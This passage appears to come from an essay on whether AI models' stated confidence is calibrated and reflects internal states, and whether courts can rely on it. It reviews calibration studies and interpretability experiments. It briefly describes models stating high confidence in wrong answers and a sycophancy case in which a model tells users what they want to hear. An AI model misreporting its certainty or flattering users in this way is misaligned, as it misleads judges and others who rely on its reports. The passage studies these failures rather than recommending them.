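One possible safeguard is to require judges to decide before they consult the machine. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling on an autistic child's medical care in which the judge had quoted ChatGPT. The court found that the program had not replaced him, because he had already reached and justified his decision when he used it. As a general rule, this test would be too strict, because it would fault a judge who changed her mind because the machine's draft exposed a real error. It would also be too lenient towards a judge who formed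 a view first but dropped it as soon as the machine disagreed.

A better test of her conviction is whether she would still convict if the phone record turned out to be false and the draft stayed the same, and whether she would have signed a draft that reached the opposite conclusion from the same file. In a close case, a good argument may properly sway her either way, so some dependence on the draft is acceptable. But a judge who would sign any competent draft, however strong the evidence against it, contributes only her signature. Researchers could look for such judges by giving participating judges mock files with drafts that argue for randomly chosen outcomes.

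How easily a judge can check an AI's answer also depends on the question. In a 2025 tax dispute, the British tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents. He stressed that the judgment was his own and that the application, which he decided on the papers, did not require him to assess anyone's honesty. A judge can compare a summary with the documents, but has no similar way to check a machine's answer about whether the defendant's sister is lying.

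Sometimes an institution requires people to accept a machine's results. Since July 2024 Australia has used an automated tool to help set funding for older people's care, and Brennan and colleagues report that human assessors can't reject its results. An assessor may agree with a result, but it would stand even if she didn't. Likewise, a judge who had to accept an AI's findings could be fully convinced of them, but her inner conviction would not affect the verdict.

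### How far judges follow a machine's advice

The best evidence on real judges comes from bail and sentencing, where courts have used simple statistical tools to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Judges changed their practice at first, then gradually moved back towards their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores in Virginia led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

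Those studies compare periods and groups that could differ in other ways. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly chose whether the judge would see a risk assessment before a defendant's first hearing. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

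The judges in the bail studies clearly did not simply defer to the tools. But the tools gave them a score predicting the future, which an experienced judge may feel entitled to set aside. A language model can produce a finding about the past, give reasons that read like a judgment, and answer each objection. That could be much harder to resist, especially late in the day with forty files left, and the bail studies can't show how much harder.

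Resisting the system reduces a judge's mistakes only if she is right more often than it is. A judge who lets "95 percent" help to convince her therefore needs to know how often the system is right when it gives that figure.

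## Does stated confidence match how often a model is right?

To find out how often a system is right when its stated confidence is 95 percent, researchers first need a way to get a confidence level for each answer. The three usual methods often give different levels for the same answer.

### Asking, reading and sampling

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to follow its answer with a number from 0 to 100, called its stated confidence. This works on any system, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret, and it is the number a judge would see.

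Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its answer. If it has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the defendant was at the scene, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, its token-probability confidence is 0.9. Free-form answers are harder to measure, because "He was at the pharmacy" and "The defendant was in the shop" may be the same answer, with its probability split between the two wordings. Reasoning models are also harder to measure, because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. By the time such a model writes "yes", it has largely settled on that answer, so the word's probability reveals little about any doubts along the way. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its finding that, in reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong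 ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

The third way is to ask the model the same question many times. If it answers "yes" in eight runs out of ten, the agreement is 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and if the model makes the same mistake in every run, the agreement is 1.0 even though the answer is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

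Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about robberies staged so that the organisers know what happened. Both get questions 4 and 9 wrong.

| Question | Answer right? | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 4 | no | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 6 | yes | 80% | 98% |
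| 7 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 8 | yes | 80% | 98% |
| 9 | no | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | yes | 80% | 98% |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

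Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80 percent, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers also all fall into one bin, and its accuracy is also 80 percent, but its average confidence is 97.6 percent, so its ECE is 0.176.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in all 16 pairs, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so it scores 1.

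Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help a court find the two mistakes, because every answer gets the same figure. If its answer to question 4 wrongly put an innocent man at the scene, the figure would be no lower than for a correct answer. Although Model B is badly overconfident, a court that knew its pattern of errors could treat every 96 as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

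A model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy and also a poor guide to which of its answers are right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time but answered only 57.2 percent of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554, while a measure based on its token probabilities reached 0.701. Sampling ten answers per question gave 0.999, but that figure is inflated because Cacioli counted how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key, whereas a court could only count how many agreed.

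### Findings up to 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported a hopeful early result for models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

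Those were mostly models trained only to predict text. Further training on human feedback, which turns such a model into a chatbot, tended to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence worked better than using those probabilities. It often halved the ECE, though the remaining error can still be large. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models asked for their confidence were mostly overconfident, though less so as they became more capable.

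### Models in 2025 and 2026

Models are still overconfident on average, but this varies with how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions. This pattern is a problem for a court, which most needs help in hard cases.

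In one of the six sets, the researchers could check each stated confidence against the true probability, which they took from American life tables. They told the models a person's sex and current age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. Across the whole set, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models.

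The best models of early 2026 did well on *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a deliberately tricky test of 200 multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been present, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The test uses the Brier score, the rule from Herrmann and Levinstein's example of paying people for honest probabilities. Here it is an average squared error, so lower is better. Guessing at random while stating 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so a good score doesn't guarantee both. In the robbery example, Model A would score 0.16 and Model B about 0.18, although only Model B's figures give any clue to which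 answers are wrong.

More recent systems still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, as it may well be in a long case file.

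In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave each of 33 models up to 1,500 exam-style questions, and 28 passed a screen that fails any model that remains highly confident in nearly all its errors. This makes Cacioli's smaller study from April 2026, in which stated confidence failed a similar screen in all seven frontier models tested, look too pessimistic. In the larger study, AUROC, which measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, ranged from 0.498 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even at 0.806, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence in roughly one pair in five.

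A single score for a model can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied and professional subjects but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some improvements between versions came from lower confidence in wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident than Opus 4.1 on questions that both got wrong. But Google's Gemma 4 31B beat its predecessor mainly by making fewer confident mistakes, and its average confidence on its new mistakes was still 90.8 percent.

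Cacioli also compared the results for 20 of the models with their results on a separate set of questions, where they had to say after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. A model's AUROC on one test did not predict its AUROC on the other. The questions differed too, so the change in format may not fully explain this. Still, article 353 requires a yes or a no, and a model that gives sensible percentages may be worse at saying whether it is convinced.

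The law expects reflection to make jurors surer of the right things, and reasoning often does the same for models, though not always. The life-expectancy results suggest that it helps, and in *ConfidenceBench* GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they worked on a problem, and the second figure was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse after reasoning. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. One possible reason, suggested in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), is that a stated figure may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was, whether or not it was sound.

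### Calibration on legal questions

Few legal questions have agreed answers, and those researchers have used are mostly about law rather than facts. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The model must pick what that case decided from five statements. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

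In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose one of the statements in 60 percent of the cases where none was right, with an average confidence of 91 percent in those wrong choices. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions for two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Ignoring every GPT-6 Luna answer with a confidence below 90 percent would still have removed many of its errors, but finding that cut-off required questions with known answers. The weakness that Kadavath and colleagues noticed with "none of the above" is serious for a court, which must often conclude that neither side's account is proven.

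John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer systems 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or more in 19 scenarios, Perplexity in 9, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 4. All three did comparatively badly on the ten scenarios about specific performance, a remedy that a 2018 amendment had changed. The instructions to answer as a senior jurist equal to a Supreme Court judge and to reach a definite conclusion may have inflated the systems' stated confidence.

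Predicting judgments is closer to what courts do, but it treats whatever the judges decided as the right answer. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) provides a dataset of how the judges of the European Court of Human Rights voted in each case, so that researchers can compare a program's confidence with how divided the judges were. If five of seven judges find a violation, a program that matched them would give that outcome a probability of about 71 percent. The programs in the study matched the judges' votes only to a limited extent. Even a perfect match would show that a program could identify which cases divide judges, but not that it could tell whether the majority was right.

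Researchers have studied how models apply reasonable doubt by comparing them with people. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study of simulated sexual assault trials in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a higher threshold for guilt than human jurors and showed less random variation. That could mean that the models follow the standard more closely, or that they acquit too many guilty people. A single verdict, like the acquittal in the mock trial that UNC School of Law describes, can't show whether a model is calibrated. None of this work measures how often a model is right when it declares guilt proven beyond reasonable doubt.

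### Carrying calibration into a courtroom

Because courts rarely learn who was guilty, a model's calibration on criminal trials has to carry over from other tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that this carry-over can't be guaranteed without further assumptions. Applied to trials, their proof starts with two possible worlds in which a certain kind of case file looks the same. A quarter of the defendants with such a file are guilty in one world, and three quarters are in the other. A model that has only the files and its earlier training must give the same probability of guilt in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

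The proof rules out a guarantee, but calibration may still carry over between tasks in practice, and how well it does so varies. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. On new kinds of task, the predictions retained some value but were poorly calibrated. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a sharper difference between two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence rose and fell with its accuracy on one, but on the other it stated 100 percent confidence in eleven of twelve factual answers and 95 percent in the twelfth, regardless of whether they were right.

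A few known answers from the new task can help correct a model's confidence. Afrin and Shihab studied small models that graded other models' answers in eight subjects, and tried to correct their confidence with simple formulas. A formula fitted to another subject made the confidence figures worse in 13 percent of cases, and a more flexible one did so in 34 percent. When they fitted the simpler formula to just 16 known answers from the new subject, the share fell to 9 percent. Even 16 known answers would be hard to find for contested criminal trials, and the cases that later evidence settles, such as those where a DNA sample survived, are unlikely to be typical.

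### Calibration added from outside

Afrin and Shihab found temperature scaling the most useful correction. It converts a model's stated confidence to odds and raises them to a fixed power, which researchers choose by comparing the model's past confidence with its past results. If the power is one half, a confidence of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81 percent. That is close to the actual accuracy of a model that is right 80 percent of the time when it states 95 percent.

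A court clerk with a conversion table could apply this correction without reading the case files. In the robbery example, it would turn Model B's 98s into 87.5 and its 96s into 83, cutting its ECE from 0.176 to about 0.07. Its AUROC would stay at 1 because the correction doesn't change the order of the figures. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, scaling fitted to the new subject reduced the average ECE from 0.393 to 0.254 and left the AUROC at 0.611. The correction is based on past results, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model reports its own state more faithfully.

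A model can be well calibrated without looking at the evidence. If 80 percent of the defendants in a court are guilty, a program that prints "guilty, 80 percent" for every one of them has an ECE of 0, like Model A.

A model can also learn to give calibrated probabilities by copying another model's. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce a decision model's probabilities on 10,000 legal questions, without giving it the right answers. The ECE of Qwen's token probabilities fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than the decision model's. This result is compatible with Qwen having learned to make a real estimate of its own, since it had to work out a probability for passages it had never seen, but Qwen may instead have learned which features of a passage go with which of the decision model's probabilities.

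A model's stated confidence may vary sensibly from question to question and still have little to do with that particular model's abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions, including 1,000 legal ones. If models know their own abilities, a model that answers yes where another answers no should tend to do better on that question. After allowing for overall differences in accuracy, they found no such tendency. Claude's self-assessment matched Gemini's performance about as well as its own. Kadavath and colleagues had worried in 2022 that a model might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer, although their two models did predict their own success slightly better than each other's.

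Moran and Whiting asked the model only for a yes or a no, and on the legal questions they asked for it before the model had tried to answer. A percentage that a model states after working through a file could be based on more than general difficulty. To find out, researchers have to examine what the model computes before it writes the number.

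## Does stated confidence come from an internal state?

When a model that has read the pharmacy file writes "95 percent", it produces that number through a very long calculation. Unlike with a juror, researchers with access to the model can alter some of the intermediate results and see whether the number changes.

### Recording activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers. At every token, each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the reverse.

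To test whether a model's activations at some position contain information about confidence, researchers train a probe to predict the model's stated confidence from those activations. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when stating its confidence. The case file could have affected the activations and the stated number separately.

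Only an intervention can rule that out. Steering adds a direction to the activations and shows whether the stated number moves with it. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, for example from a run on the full pharmacy file into a run on a file without the shop assistant's identification. If the number from the full file returns, the copied activations were enough to restore it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its activations with their average over many questions, and shows whether the model needed it. Researchers can also block attention between two positions, so that one no longer receives information directly from the other. As a control, they repeat the intervention at a neighbouring position that shouldn't matter. If only the original intervention has an effect, something at that position helped produce the number.

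### Computed on request or stored in advance

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all of these methods to compare two accounts of stated confidence. One is that a model works out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. The other is that it forms an estimate as it produces the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. A number worked out on request could still be a sincere assessment, but it would be odd to call it a report of a state the model was already in, the kind of report article 353 asks of a juror.

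The Google DeepMind team mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. After Gemma answered each question, the team showed it the question and its answer again and had it rate how likely the answer was to be correct, without any reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma answered 77 percent of the questions correctly, and its ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

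In the second prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for a rating that follows. Attention only carries information forwards, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If they already contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, Gemma formed that signal before reading the request. The prompt first introduces the answer as one the model gave earlier, which might hint that an assessment is coming, but it doesn't mention confidence until later.

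### Following the signal through Gemma

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers to which Gemma had given the highest possible confidence rating and for 25 to which it had given the lowest. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for high confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't simply be one that separates right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma writes its rating, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

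In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what Gemma had answered. Its confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Copying back the original activations in a single layer restored 24.3 percent of the lost confidence when done at the line break, but none when done one token later.

The line break could still be carrying the content of the answer, with later layers working out a rating from it. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between questions. Suppose Gemma is almost certain that a hare's nest is called a form, but doubtful about its answer on an obscure footballer. If the line break carries confidence, moving activations from the footballer question into the hare question should lower the rating, even though the text is still about hares. Such swaps did lower ratings,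 and swaps in the other direction raised them. Any swap disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings, and those swaps changed the ratings less.

Blocking attention between tokens showed how the signal travels. With a very short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the last token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21 percent. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent, with the effect in earlier layers. The rating therefore doesn't seem to depend on the last token attending directly to the question and answer. The signal goes from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating.

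Other routes matter too. In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking the direct path from the line break to the last token had no effect, probably because the signal can pass through the hundred or so tokens in between. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the whole answer, 70 percent of the ratings changed, compared with 40 percent when only the line break kept access. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call retrieval of a stored signal the dominant mechanism, but not the only one.

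Probes could read Gemma's confidence at many positions, including the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. Probes alone would therefore not have distinguished the line break from the token after it. The team also checked whether the interventions had pushed the model into a state it never normally enters. The altered activations mostly stayed within the range of normal variation. Strong steering took them slightly outside it, but did so just as much at the neighbouring token, where it had no effect.

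The main findings held on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with ratings from 0 to 100, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They held only partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but ablating it had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the signal.

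For short factual answers, then, the evidence indicates that Gemma's stated confidence comes from an internal state. Changing that state changes the stated confidence in the expected direction, and the state exists before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether an instruction to sound certain would change the internal state or only the words.

### More than the probability of the words

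A sceptic could accept all this and still think that the stored signal is only fluency. When Gemma writes "form", it gives that word some probability. The rating may just repeat that probability, so that words with a high probability get a high rating.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the ratings with six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and the probability of the least likely token. Together, the summaries explained only 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. Intervening at the token just before the answer, where Gemma selects the answer's first word, didn't affect the ratings. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Neuroscientists call this a second-order account of confidence. It allows a decision-maker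 to notice a mistake after making it, because the evaluation draws on more than the signal that produced the decision.

In the same experiments, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75, so the evaluation isn't necessarily a better guide to the truth. The extra 38 percent is about Gemma's confidence, and much of it may have little to do with whether Gemma is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

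### Accuracy information that the number leaves out

A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt each problem 50 times and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began its solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction in the activations that had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model solved a problem. In separate runs, they asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem, and found the direction that best predicted its stated confidence.

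The two directions were almost at right angles in every layer. The cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are exactly 90 degrees apart. Such a low value is not very surprising, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles. Readings along perpendicular directions can also be closely related. For example, north and east are at right angles, but along a road that runs north-east, the towns further north are also further east.

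Miao and Ungar therefore also deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a probe for stated confidence kept at least 96 percent of its predictive power. The strongest correlation they could find between the directions for accuracy and those for stated confidence was 0.40, and in most layers it was lower. In these models, the information about accuracy in the activations does seem largely separate from the confidence the model states, which the researchers call "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

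Some of their other evidence is weaker. The relation between the two directions became sharply negative when a prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, which they attribute to reasoning contaminating the confidence signal. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change. They also steered Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65 percent up to 99 and down to 23. But they derived the steering direction using prompts with added notes that dictated a level of confidence, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong, so the direction may partly represent how cautious the model has been told to sound. Gemma gave its ratings in the DeepMind experiments without such notes.

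Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each problem, and steered the model's stated confidence to match. This cut Mistral's ECE on mathematics from 0.351 to 0.033. Unlike a clerk's conversion table, the method uses information about the particular problem. But the researchers supplied the link between the accuracy signal and the stated number, so the result doesn't show that the model can report its own accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tries to build that link into the model by training reasoning models to state a calibrated probe's score themselves.

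### When only the scale is wrong

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without revealing any information that the stated confidence lacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer forecasting questions from news articles, such as where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear in court. A probe on its activations had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model gave a 93 percent probability were right only 70 percent of the time.

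But the probe and the stated probabilities were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe had been trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and a table fitted to the same outcomes could probably have corrected much of the model's overconfidence without using its internal states. In this model the gap is mostly one of scale, like that of a juror who says "certain" where others would say "fairly sure". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in another setting, where most of the probe's apparent advantage was already present in the model's own output and resulted from a misplaced threshold.

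The gap was larger in GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model not trained for forecasting. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and the probe kept a clear advantage after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already mentioned a probability in its reasoning. A difference in scale can't explain the gap, because rescaling stated confidence doesn't change its AUROC. GLM-4.5-Air's activations contained some information about which forecasts would fail that was missing from its stated confidence.

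The same researchers removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's reading still usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This is a problem for anyone who, like Gless, wants a machine's reasons to describe how it decided, but it counts in favor of the stated probability, which changed with the evidence even when the explanation didn't.

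A larger model from the same family stated almost the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first, which is consistent with the model forming an estimate early and storing it. This is a problem for a legal rule that expects conviction to come from deliberation, because the model's written reasoning may have contributed little to its confidence.

### Confidence in whatever the model said

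Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for what inside a language model makes its stated confidence too high. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models that had given wrong answers with great confidence. In a second run, they replaced the wrong answer with the true one and changed nothing else. They then selected the cases where this made the model much less confident, and traced which connections inside the model caused the drop.

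The researchers measured the gap between the model's average score for high ratings, such as 85 or 90, and its average score for low ones, such as 10 or 15. Removing the 3,000 most important connections shrank this gap by 74 to 79 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, has roughly 528,000 connections in total. The same components mattered for different sets of questions, but only three of the ten most important were also among the top ten for recalling the facts.

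A control experiment suggests why the true answer, oddly, lowers a model's confidence. The model had answered "architect" when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers tried four kinds of replacement and measured the average change in the gap, which started at about 10 points.

| Kind of replacement | Example | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
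| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

"Politician" and "board game" did about equal damage. The circuit seems to raise confidence in an answer because the model gave it, whether or not the answer is true. A juror who defends her first impression only because it was hers would be doing something similar.

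Zhao and colleagues set aside the cases in which the true answer made the model more confident, so their experiment doesn't show that stated confidence as a whole is unrelated to the truth. When they traced those cases separately, they found a different circuit that shared none of the ten main components. The figure of 74 to 79 percent therefore applies only to a selected kind of overconfident mistake. A standard formula applied to the stated numbers also fixed the problem better than editing the circuit did, with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all four comparisons.

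A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect errors in the material it works from. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted an error in an earlier step, such as a result ten times too large. A probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error that weren't in its training data. The models' answers contained no words of doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always gave the highest or lowest rating, and were wrong about equally often with each. The researchers think the rating is a crude check on whether the answer looks plausible.

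The probe was no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would spoil the final answer. That estimate is rough, because the instruction-tuned models solved fewer than a third of the problems even without planted errors, which left few right answers to spoil. Still, the result shows that it is ambiguous to say a model "knows" about an error. Suppose the phone record in the pharmacy file has the wrong hour. A model's activations might differ from those it would have with the right hour, without that difference affecting its verdict. Goel and colleagues state that they have shown only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

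### What a probe can fail to show

The evidence for hidden knowledge depends on probes measuring what researchers think they measure, and several studies give reasons to doubt that they do. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give conflicting answers to a question. In most of their tests on factual questions, a program given only the words of the question did just as well. Such a probe may have learned that questions about obscure people are hard, which anyone could tell from the question alone. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including the length of the answer and accidental regularities in the set of questions.

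A probe can also work on one kind of sentence and fail on another. Herrmann and Levinstein had found that the word "not" can cause this failure, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a severe case. In some early layers, a probe that was nearly perfect on simple statements labeled almost all true negations false and almost all false ones true. The probe worked on both kinds of statement in the middle layers. A court's expert who picked the wrong layer could therefore report the opposite of what the model's activations indicated.

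*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on several others but failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training a probe on every kind at once solved the problem, but only for kinds of falsehood that the researchers had thought to include. Contested testimony differs from trivia more than any of these kinds differ from one another.

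Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Ghosh and colleagues found that, in models with at most 7 billion parameters, slightly different wordings of the request produced ratings that barely correlated with one another. If a witness's certainty depended on whether counsel asked "How sure are you?" or "How certain are you?", a court would doubt that either answer described a settled state of mind. Gemma's ratings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.63 between two runs that put the rating instructions in different places, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't test small changes in wording.

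### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of the evidence for a gap comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Very small models can give confidence scores that hardly count as reports of an internal state. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on degraded images. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one where it was right only 22 percent of the time.

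Some stronger models do much better than that, as Cacioli's comparison of 33 models showed. If a model's stated confidence already captures more of what can be known about its accuracy, a probe may find less to add. But GLM-4.5-Air shows that a gap can exist in a model well above the smallest sizes. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's activations just before an answer carry two largely independent signals, one that predicts its stated confidence and one that predicts its calibrated confidence. But a probe on the same activations predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, so there was little hidden knowledge for the stated confidence to leave out.

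The positive result may not carry over to legal findings either. Kumaran and colleagues used answers a few words long and, in most experiments, forbade any reasoning. A finding about a disputed robbery would take pages, and Magistral's results suggest that the confidence signal spreads out as a model reasons. The companies behind the strongest models generally don't release the weights, so only they can repeat these experiments on those models. A court could refuse to use a system until its developer had tested whether its stated confidence reflects an internal state.

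### A report with a cause can still be inaccurate

The DeepMind experiments show that stated confidence has an internal cause, and the other studies show that it doesn't always reflect the information about accuracy in the model's activations. Both can be true because the internal state that produces stated confidence doesn't have to be the best indicator of whether the answer is right.

Suppose a juror says she is 95 percent sure the phone record places the defendant near the pharmacy. Another juror has noticed over two weeks that she tends to be wrong when she answers quickly, as she did this time, so he can predict her mistakes better than she can. Her report is still sincere, because it comes from how sure she is, but she doesn't take her haste into account.

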